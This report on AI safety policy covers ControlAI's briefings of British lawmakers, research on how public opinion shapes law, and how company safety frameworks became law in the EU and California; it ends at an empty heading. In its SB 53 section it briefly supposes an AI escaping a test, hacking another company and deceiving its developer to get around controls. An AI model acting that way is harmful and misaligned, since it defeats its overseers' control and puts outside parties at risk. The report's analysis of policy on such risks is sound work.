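ControlAI has run the best-documented campaign to brief lawmakers on extinction risk. The campaign started in Britain in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts, and about three ControlAI staff work directly on persuading parliamentarians there.

Its method has five steps. Staff first write to politicians they don't know, including those with no record of interest in AI. They then brief the politicians and ask them to sign a statement. They encourage supporters to speak publicly, and finally to act in Parliament, for example by calling a debate or proposing an amendment.

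*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how García Martínez, a ControlAI policy adviser, first reached lawmakers. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI, but this was slow. Cold emails worked better than expected, provided someone kept following up. Busy politicians didn't seem to mind the follow-ups, and a few even thanked García Martínez for persisting. At the end of each 45-minute briefing, García Martínez tries to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

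The briefing relies heavily on other people's authority. If an unknown adviser opens by saying that AI could cause extinction, the politician asks how, and the adviser struggles to answer convincingly. So García Martínez opens with the one-sentence statement from 2023 and hands over the list of signatories. Some parliamentarians are surprised to find Bill Gates on it. Others suspect hype, and García Martínez replies that scientists such as Hinton give the same warning and that some company employees were willing to give up valuable shares to speak out.

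Engagious found that such warnings had little effect on conservative voters, but warnings from similar figures seem to influence British politicians. This may be because politicians have to defend their positions to colleagues and journalists, and "Nobel laureates are worried" is easier to repeat than a technical argument. García Martínez similarly argues that politicians who can't restate the argument won't want to speak about it.

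ControlAI's statement is milder than the group's final goal, a ban on superintelligence, and politicians can sign it without supporting that ban. The statement repeats the experts' warning about extinction, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Even so, people told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

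By May 5, 2026, 125 politicians had signed, according to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The campaign also led to two debates in the Lords.

In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, proposed an amendment called NC12 to a government cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause severe, large-scale harm to human life. It would also require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. This shows that some signatories will back specific legal powers, but it doesn't show that Parliament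 wants them, because any MP can propose an amendment and the Commons had not considered NC12 when the evaluation came out.

### What the signing rate measures

García Martínez reports that one in three of the lawmakers briefed up to mid-May 2025 signed. The evaluation a year later puts the rate at 48.5 percent, which Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's head, rounds to one in two. The later figure covers a longer period and excludes politicians who supported the campaign before their meeting or signed without one. Excluding existing supporters should lower the rate, so it can't explain the rise.

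Some politicians probably signed months after an early briefing, and later briefings probably succeeded more often. ControlAI had improved its pitch by then, and being the hundredth signatory is less risky than being the first. The evaluation counts more than 160 meetings. If 48.5 percent of 160 politicians signed after a briefing, that is about 78 people, so roughly 47 of the 125 signed without a briefing or before theirs began. This estimate is rough because some meetings may not fit the definition, but it suggests that many signatories didn't need a briefing.

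Neither rate measures how many politicians ControlAI persuaded. Those who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation, and some may have agreed with the statement all along. But ControlAI deserves credit for most of the signatures. When its campaign began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk, so hardly any of the signers would have signed without being asked.

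ControlAI could test whether its briefings move lawmakers in a country where it has just started work. It could offer briefings to a random half of the legislators first, and initially send the rest only the statement. After six months, it would compare everyone in the two groups, including those who refused to meet. Camp and colleagues analysed their briefings this way and found that an advocate who got almost every meeting he wanted had no measurable effect.

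Emails from voters produced few signatures directly. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and the evaluation credits these with five to ten signatories, or at most one per thousand emails. The emails may also have made politicians more willing to accept a briefing. ControlAI is still investing in these emails and, by its own count, has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials.

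### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that its recruitment was among the fastest and most efficient. Its authors disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

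Five of the campaigns are hard to compare with ControlAI's. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors. Results UK counted members of parliamentary groups, which politicians can join without endorsing a policy. The Conservative Environment Network asked MPs to support broad principles, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of MPs who already opposed climate policies. The other three campaigns asked national politicians to endorse a specific measure. Zero Hour wanted a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask a binding climate law.

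The table divides each campaign's signatures by its length, first for all politicians and then for MPs only.

| Campaign | Signatories per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 |
| Big Ask | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI looks much less exceptional when one counts only MPs, who have the most power over legislation. It recruited MPs at about the same rate as Zero Hour, which had only one or two staff working on Parliament. Zero Hour's rate is also an average over more than five years, and the group probably recruited faster at first, when the MPs who were easiest to persuade had not yet joined.

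According to the evaluation, Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net zero target, and 61 percent of the public favoured an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began. ControlAI, by contrast, asked politicians to endorse a concern most of them had barely heard of. Matching an established climate campaign under those conditions is impressive, but it doesn't justify the claim that no comparable campaign had fewer resources.

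Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign is the most useful comparison because it ended in a law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. Friends of the Earth had far more staff than ControlAI, and the public already accepted climate change. The campaign's success suggests that MPs' signatures are more valuable when many voters are asking for the same thing, although we can't tell from one campaign which part mattered most.

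### Access to ministers

British governments introduce most of the bills that become law, so ministers usually matter more than ordinary MPs. AI companies and their allies meet ministers far more often than safety campaigners do. The evaluation used official disclosures to count at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from October 2024 to December 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI.

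Ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 meetings, or about five a week, and none were with ControlAI. Industry outnumbered everyone else there by almost nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department's ministers, more than the 28 that everyone outside the industry had combined.

These numbers don't prove that companies dictated policy. Ministers also meet companies about investment, jobs and public services, and ControlAI chose to focus on ordinary MPs. The disclosures also leave out informal contact and meetings with special advisers, so they could miss some of the access that both campaigners and the industry have. But a minister who hears about AI from companies several times a week will need a strong reason to side with an MP who had one 45-minute briefing. ControlAI has also briefed the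 Prime Minister's office, and the French adviser Charbel-Raphaël would probably say it should spend more of its time on such meetings.

### Briefing Congress

In the United States, campaigners mostly meet lawmakers' staff. In about nine months, the equivalent of just over one full-time ControlAI employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. Staff prepare the member's positions and can raise an issue again when a bill appears, so meeting them may be as useful as meeting the member. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying a legislator's staff changed the legislator's public position when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, but the same pitch inside the capitol building had no effect. Most safety groups would rather not take staff to dinner, but the result suggests that a relaxed conversation achieves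 more than a formal presentation.

Congressional offices also welcome help with their own questions. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a programme that connects researchers with congressional offices. In a pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence about children and young people, including briefs, speakers and policy analysis. The programme's own team then ran a randomised trial in Congress and reports that the programme affected how lawmakers used research evidence in legislation.

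The researchers answered the questions an office had, while ControlAI raises a problem the office may never have considered and asks for a global prohibition on superintelligence. ControlAI declines to support measures that don't address extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres. This keeps its message clear but gives a staffer whose boss is worried about data centres less reason to call back. A group that offered help with smaller bills might have more conversations but end up with less ambitious laws.

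### Little time, and a long way from a signature to a vote

Most lawmakers' offices have nobody who can study AI properly. British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians in the briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Unstated assumptions are another common obstacle. For example, one parliamentarian thought a company's board would naturally stop any project that was too dangerous.

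A politician with so little time has to rely on people they trust, such as Nobel laureates, colleagues or the legislature's own staff. Safety campaigners can use this, as ControlAI does with its list of names, but so can opponents with a famous sceptic or a large local employer on their side. A politician who adopted a position on one person's authority may drop it after hearing from a different authority.

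Politicians are also polite, and García Martínez notes that they rarely tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. ControlAI therefore pays attention to whether they sign, introduce a colleague or offer to sponsor an event. These actions are much better signs of support than compliments, but politicians still risk little by taking them. The roughly 46 MPs who had signed by May 2026 made up about 7 percent of the Commons, and none of them had to defy a party leader to sign.

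The People's Pledge, a campaign for an EU referendum, shows that MPs will sometimes defy their party. In October 2011, seven months after the campaign began, 81 Conservative MPs voted for a referendum against their party's instructions. Many had opposed the EU for years, and the public and much of the press agreed with them. ControlAI's signatories have had less time to form their convictions and hear from far fewer voters. A recorded vote on an amendment like NC12, with the government opposed, would show how many of them will support what they signed when doing so could hurt them politically.

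## How often does public opinion become law?

Americans who want a new federal policy usually don't get it, even when they are a large majority. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page tracked 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. When 80 percent of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it within four years about 43 percent of the time. Narrow majorities got the change they wanted about 30 percent of the time.

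Majorities that oppose a change get their way much more often, because it is easier to block a law in the United States than to pass one. This puts AI safety campaigners at a disadvantage, since they want new rules. For several of those rules, 65 to 80 percent of voters are in support, but judging by this record, a proposal that popular is still more likely to fail than to pass.

### Attention makes opinion count for more

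Public opinion influences policy. The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the published research in 2003 and concluded that the effect is substantial, grows when people find an issue important, and remains strong after accounting for interest groups, parties and elites. In 2006 he argued that such estimates were too high because they relied on polls. Pollsters mostly ask about issues in the news, where politicians have the most reason to follow the public, so these studies miss the many bills that hardly anyone has heard of.

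For a later book on Congress, Burstein studied a representative sample of policy proposals, whether or not they were well known. He found that the public can get what it wants, but mainly on the few issues that attract its attention. Organised interests did little on most of the other proposals either, and many bills failed because nobody pushed hard for them. Burstein also points out in *Public Opinion, Public Policy, and Democracy* (2010) that few researchers have studied whether opinion affects how agencies carry out laws.

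Attention matters most when the public and organised interests want different things. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and few people are watching. William Gormley later used the term "board room politics" for the way officials and industry settle complex issues among themselves when the public pays little attention.

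Research on business lobbying broadly fits this. Mark Smith examined 2,364 issues on which American business was largely united over four decades, and found that its success rose and fell with the public mood and with which party held more seats in Congress. Unity didn't guarantee victory, partly because an issue that unites all of business tends to attract attention. Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues studied 98 issues before Congress and found that the side with more money, lobbyists and members was only modestly more likely to win.

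A single AI bill can involve both kinds of politics. The public may argue about whether to regulate AI companies at all, but probably not about the definition of a frontier model or the wording of an exemption from audits. Lobbyists have their best chance to weaken a popular bill by changing those details.

### Do only the affluent get what they want?

Gilens and Page are best known for the stronger claim that average citizens have little or no independent influence on American policy. For each of the 1,779 proposals, they used the original poll to estimate support among people with a median income and people at the 90th percentile, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed each proposal.

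They measured the balance between groups as ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1), where F is the number of groups in favour, O is the number opposed, and a group with a mild preference counts as half. If five groups strongly oppose a proposal and none support it, the score is ln 1 − ln 6, or about −1.79. The first group to strongly support it raises the score by 0.69, to −1.10, while the fifth adds only 0.18. They therefore assumed that a campaign's first supporting group matters much more than its fifth.

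When Gilens and Page considered average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups separately, each seemed to influence policy. When they put all three into one statistical model, the effect of average citizens almost vanished. A proposal's chance of adoption stayed at about 30 percent whether few or many average citizens favoured it. That chance rose from 18 to 45 percent as support among affluent citizens went from one in five to four in five, and from 16 to 47 percent as interest groups went from strongly opposed to strongly in favour.

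The main criticism is that middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so it is very hard to tell whom the government is following. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, looked at the same proposals and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 percent of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent won 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The affluent were more successful at getting new policies adopted. The government adopted 37 percent of the proposals that only the affluent favoured and 26 percent of those that only the middle-income group favoured.

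Enns makes a more technical objection in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026). In his original research, Gilens based his conclusion only on proposals on which income groups differed. Enns argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of cases disappears or reverses when the sets are combined. Four invented proposals show how this can happen.

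| Proposal | Who favours it more | Support among low earners | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The affluent | 30% | 30% |
| B | The affluent | 50% | 40% |
| C | Low earners | 60% | 20% |
| D | Low earners | 80% | 30% |

B has 20 points more support among low earners than A, which raises its chance of adoption by 10 points. The same is true of D compared with C. But D is far more popular with low earners than A and has the same chance of adoption, so someone who ignored the second column would see no benefit from low earners' support.

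The affluent also have an advantage in the example, since the proposals they like more do better at a given level of support. Enns found the same advantage in the real data. In a 2026 exchange on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns that this sounds close to what people already took from Gilens's work. Enns replied that lawmakers don't have polls detailed enough to compare income groups, so something else must explain the pattern. He also thinks the difference matters for campaigners, because there would be no point in mobilising average citizens if politicians ignored them.

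In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens answered an earlier version of the argument that most people get what they want anyway. He argued that agreeing with the affluent is not an adequate substitute for influence. He is right that a group has no power of its own if it wins only when richer people agree with it. But the critics have shown that the data can't establish that average citizens are in that position.

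None of this changes the low success rate of popular proposals, which is the more useful result for people who want AI rules. Among proposals where at least one major interest group took a side, most groups opposed the change in 55 percent of cases and favoured it in 36 percent. Business groups had more influence overall than mass-membership groups, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in a typical issue. Individual groups of the two kinds had about equal influence. A new membership organisation could therefore matter even in a field full of industry lobbyists, although the whole model accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in which proposals succeeded.

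### Demand falls once the government acts

Support for government action can fall because the government has acted. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared annual American polls on federal spending with what Congress appropriated from 1977 to 1991. His model is

R = P\* − P

where P\* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is its demand for more. If Congress raises P and nothing else changes, demand falls, much as a thermostat stops calling for heat when the room is warm enough.

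Wlezien measured net demand for spending as the percentage of people who thought the government spent too little minus the percentage who thought it spent too much. For defence, each 1 percent real increase in appropriations lowered net demand by 2.7 points. Net demand also rose with hostility towards the Soviet Union, and by about 11.5 points a year for reasons outside the model. If appropriations grew 10 percent in a year when feelings about the Soviet Union stayed the same, net demand would fall by about 15 points (11.5 − 27).

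The public reacted much less to social spending. A 1 percent increase across health, education, welfare, cities and the environment lowered demand by 0.18 points, and people mostly responded to the total rather than to individual programmes. Wlezien found no reliable response on crime, foreign aid or space exploration. He suggests that people adjust their views only where they regularly hear what the government is doing. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), he and Stuart Soroka report that news coverage gives the public a fairly good idea of which way policy is moving, and that the whole public responds, not just its best-informed members.

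People responded to Congress's decision to appropriate money, which the press reported, but not separately to the spending that followed. If regulation works the same way, a weak but widely reported AI law could satisfy much of the public's demand for regulation before a regulator had inspected any companies. A campaign that accepts a weak law as a first step might then struggle to win a second one.

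But AI regulation may not follow this pattern. Lawmakers can't raise it by 1 percent, and most people would struggle to judge how strict a testing law is. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues also argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the thermostat pattern applies to issues that divide the parties. On issues of cultural change, for example, opinion follows long trends instead of swinging back. Majorities of both parties want stricter AI rules, so AI doesn't yet look like a typical partisan issue, though it could become one.

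### Politicians misjudge what their voters want

Politicians who want to follow public opinion may still misjudge it. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) used 3,765 American politicians' estimates of opinion in their own districts on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state legislative politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans more so than Democrats. Broockman and Skovron suggest this was partly because conservative citizens had been contacting legislators more often.

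Congressional staff make similar mistakes. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior staff on five issues in 2016. About nine in ten underestimated support in their own state or district for background checks on gun buyers. Staff who had more contact with business groups tended to judge opinion less accurately. These mistakes matter because staff tell members what voters think, and because AI safety campaigners mostly meet staff.

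Later research questions whether the error always runs in a conservative direction. Researchers interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* found less sign of a general conservative bias but a large "false consensus effect", meaning that people in influential positions assume the public agrees with them. When researchers in another experiment encouraged officials not to project their own views onto voters, the officials projected their views less but got no better at identifying what the majority wanted.

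If legislators tend to overestimate how many voters share their views (a false consensus effect), this would help AI safety campaigners with legislators who already fear AI and hurt them with those who think the danger is science fiction. Sending sceptical legislators a poll may not help much, because few legislators look at such data. Letters and calls from constituents are harder to ignore, and they seem to be one of the ways politicians form their impressions of public opinion.

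### Did the public lead Congress on AI?

Schiff's study of early AI policy is the most direct evidence on whether Congress follows the public's interest in AI. He collected about 4.9 million tweets from 2017 to 2019 with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He sorted them by whether they mentioned innovation and the economy, ethics and social effects, or competition between countries. A tweet could fall into more than one category.

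In weeks when the public tweeted about AI one standard deviation more than usual, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets about it than their average of 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. Extra tweets from Congress were associated with only about 2 percent more from the public. A second model, which allowed for delays of up to two weeks and included the newspaper articles, also suggested that Congress followed the public.

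The pattern depended on the subject.

| Subject of the tweets | Increase in Congress's tweets | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 22% | Yes |
| Innovation and the economy | 20% | Yes |
| Ethics and social effects | 13% | No |
| Competition between countries | 4% | No |

Ethics, a category that includes safety, went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half in three years, while its share of the public's tweets barely grew. Members of Congress weren't clearly following the public, and advocates, academics or journalists may have persuaded them directly.

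The result on ethics is less firm than the result on AI in general. Members of Congress sent only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, and 13 percent is not obviously different from 20 percent. People who tweet with #AI also don't represent the public well, and many probably work in technology. News events could have prompted both groups to tweet in the same week. Pablo Barberá and his colleagues studied 100 policy topics and found that the general public did not lead Congress, although politicians did follow their own party's supporters to some extent. An extra tweet or two a week is also weak evidence that public opinion becomes law.

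### Why Britain passed a climate law and Congress rejected gun checks

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 was the first national law to set binding long-term limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Friends of the Earth had started its Big Ask campaign for such a law in May 2005, with help from the singer Thom Yorke, and more than 100 organisations joined the wider climate coalition. According to lgonza and a co-author, 412 MPs, or 64 percent of the Commons, signed the campaign's motion. The Act became law three and a half years after the campaign began.

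Circumstances helped the campaign a lot. Friends of the Earth had already drafted a bill, which MPs from the three main parties put forward in 2005. David Cameron became Conservative leader that December and used the environment to change his party's image. When he backed a climate bill in 2006, the Labour government risked looking slower to act than the opposition. A Treasury review by the economist Nicholas Stern then argued that early action would cost far less than the damage from climate change. The government had also aimed since 2003 to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60 percent by 2050, so the bill made an existing goal legally binding.

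That duty fell on ministers rather than companies, so no industry faced immediate costs. Several large firms had asked for clear long-term targets so they could plan their investments. The Commons approved the final version by 463 votes to 3. The mass campaign probably got the law passed sooner and helped make it stronger, but nobody can tell whether 200,000 letters would have been enough under a hostile government.

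American gun control shows how little a large majority can achieve without such help. Since 1994 federal law has required licensed dealers to run background checks on buyers, but most private sellers can skip them. Around nine in ten Americans tell pollsters they want checks on all sales. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a bipartisan Senate proposal to extend checks to gun shows and online sales got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. The House passed broader bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on them. A 2022 law tightened checks on buyers under 21 but left most private sales exempt.

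| Condition | UK climate law, 2008 | US background checks, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | High | Very high after Sandy Hook |
| Intensity | Supporters cared more than opponents | Many opponents voted on gun rights alone |
| Organised opponents | Few and weak | National groups with members in most districts |
| Veto points | Few for a government with a majority | House, president and 60 votes in the Senate |
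| Ready bill | Yes | Yes |

Both proposals had public attention and a ready bill, so neither condition explains why only one passed. They differed in the opposition they faced and in how many places it could stop them. In 2013 the Senate's 60-vote threshold was enough to defeat the gun proposal, though a Republican House might have blocked it anyway. The proposal would have had a much easier path in a parliament where the government controls the votes. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more.

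Differences in how strongly voters felt help explain why senators opposed background checks that nine in ten people wanted. Most supporters of the checks would vote based on other issues, while a committed minority of gun owners would vote against a senator who backed them. Gilens and Page note that gun owners' groups, unlike most membership organisations, tend to oppose what the average American wants.

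Poll majorities also shrink when opponents campaign. In 2016, Nevada voters approved background checks on private gun sales by less than one percentage point, and Maine voters rejected them. Some people who support a rule in polls evidently change their minds after months of advertisements about its costs, or never cared enough to vote on it. Support for AI rules has not yet been tested in many such contests.

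A federal AI law would have to get past the same veto points as a gun law, and unlike Britain's climate law, it would impose direct costs on a few rich companies. But the gun lobby's greatest strength was the voters who supported it, and AI companies have few such voters. Far more Americans feel strongly that AI is bad for society than that it is good, so a senator who votes for safety rules has more to fear from the industry's money than from voters who support it.

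## How do safety practices inside companies become law?

The first laws on severe AI risk mostly require what leading developers were already doing. A few companies adopt a practice, others copy it, governments record it as a commitment, and eventually a legislature requires it. But voluntary practices can also make people think a law is unnecessary, an effect called crowding out.

### Safety culture began in the nuclear industry

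In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test for which its operators had switched off several safety systems. Later that year, experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency used the term "safety culture" in their report on the accident. In 1991 they defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that make safety an overriding priority and give safety issues the attention their significance warrants.

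The experts at first mostly blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident, but in 1992 they put more weight on the reactor's design and the institutions behind it. Tests at a Lithuanian plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods, which are supposed to slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers knew this but did not fix the rods, and Chernobyl's operators did not understand the danger. Safety culture therefore depends heavily on whether bad news reaches the people who need it, which careful operators can't ensure by themselves.

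After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year to spread good practices. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO revealed the grades to a gathering of utility chief executives, so that the head of a badly run plant faced embarrassment in front of his peers. INPO kept its reports from the public, which made it easier for staff to speak frankly. The industry's insurer also took the grades into account.

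Rees's title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another. An accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved. They also had little to lose by sharing what they knew, since most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO then helped force out the company's top managers. Peer pressure evidently worked much better once the regulator had acted.

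Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer after INPO's founding, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Both organizations also missed serious damage for years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid.

AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a disaster at one would probably damage them all. But they compete fiercely and guard their methods, and no American agency can shut down a frontier model the way the NRC can close a reactor. Engineers also know far less about frontier model safety than they knew about reactor safety in 1979. The industry's closest counterpart to INPO, the Frontier Model Forum, has shared safety research among developers since 2023 but does not inspect or grade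 them.

### One practice from company policy to statute

The clearest example of a company practice that became law is the published framework for managing severe risks. In it, a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them, such as holding a model back until it is better protected against theft and misuse.

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, with advice from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

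The Seoul commitments spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks to companies that had shown less interest in it, including Meta, Amazon and xAI. But the commitments carried no penalty, so they were easy to neglect. In 2025 METR counted only 12 companies with published frameworks, although 20 had promised one.

The European Union made written safety frameworks part of how it enforces the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how, and asks them to write a safety framework and send a report to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. Companies may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must then show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

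Two months later, California went further with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which made the framework itself a legal duty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. In the bill's findings, available in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not every developer was reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Lawmakers therefore used the existing practice to show that a rule was workable and, because the practice had gaps, necessary.

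| Stage | What a developer has to do | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies, from 2023 | Whatever it chose to promise | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework, set risk limits and stop if it can't stay within them | Bad publicity |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Follow a framework and report to the AI Office, or comply with the AI Act another way | A fine under the Act of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
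| California's SB 53, in force from January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it and report on risks and incidents | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

### What SB 53 added to the promise

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

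The law also covers much that the Seoul promise left out. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

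These duties make it harder for a company to break its promises in secret, but they do much less to control what it promises. SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and, unlike the Seoul commitments, doesn't require a developer to stop if it can't keep the risk down. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

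Companies have rewritten their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. SB 53 required large developers to explain such a change but not to keep the old promise. The law may even encourage vague frameworks, since companies that promise less are less likely to break their commitments.

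The penalties are modest too. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, while the EU could fine the same company at least 15 times as much. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The legislature also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. An AI might break out of a test and hack another company, but hurt nobody and cause far less than $1 billion in damage. Under the law's definition of a critical incident, the developer would apparently have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls and had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

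An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required audits to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to an Assembly committee analysis, this requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits and requires large developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

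Published safety frameworks were common by 2025 and became a legal requirement, but independent audits, which were rare, did not. The political fight over the bill also matters, but the contrast suggests that companies influence the law partly through their own practices and not only through lobbying. An advocate who wants compulsory audits would therefore gain a lot by first persuading two or three developers to pay for thorough ones.

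### Voluntary action can weaken demand for law

Companies can use the same practices to avoid regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this with experiments measuring how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded when companies took part in voluntary environmental programmes. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists.

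Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The activists' response is striking because they might be expected to see through a token gesture, and the officials' because they can act on their views directly. A company facing an expensive rule could therefore benefit from offering a much cheaper programme of its own, especially if it can persuade its competitors to join.

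In other experiments, on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, news that companies had adopted a practice could instead increase public support for a law requiring it, although the effect depended on people's politics. A company that changes its behaviour may convince people that the problem is real and the solution is affordable.

Both results make sense if public support for a law depends on how far it goes beyond existing practice. Cage-free eggs on the shelves make a cage-free law look reasonable, while a modest pollution programme makes a strict pollution law look excessive. If AI works the same way, published frameworks help campaigners who want to make them compulsory and hurt those who want a licensing system or a ban. That could be one reason campaigners disagree so much about whether to praise companies for voluntary steps. However, none of these experiments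 concerned AI, and people who think a technology might kill them may be harder to satisfy.

The economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad study the longer-term effects in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a mathematical model of companies, activists and a regulator. In the model, letting companies regulate themselves saves administrative costs but causes delay. Where an active regulator exists, companies restrain themselves to avoid being regulated. The delay might not matter much for a problem that develops slowly, but it could be very harmful with a technology that advances as quickly as AI.

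The nuclear industry is an example of such a delay. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set training requirements for plant workers. INPO was already accrediting the utilities' training programmes, and in 1985 the NRC accepted this voluntary system in place of a binding rule. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress's 1982 instruction called for mandatory requirements. The NRC issued them in 1993, following much the same approach to training as INPO. The voluntary programme provided the content of the rule but also helped to delay it by about eight years.

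### The September 2026 accord

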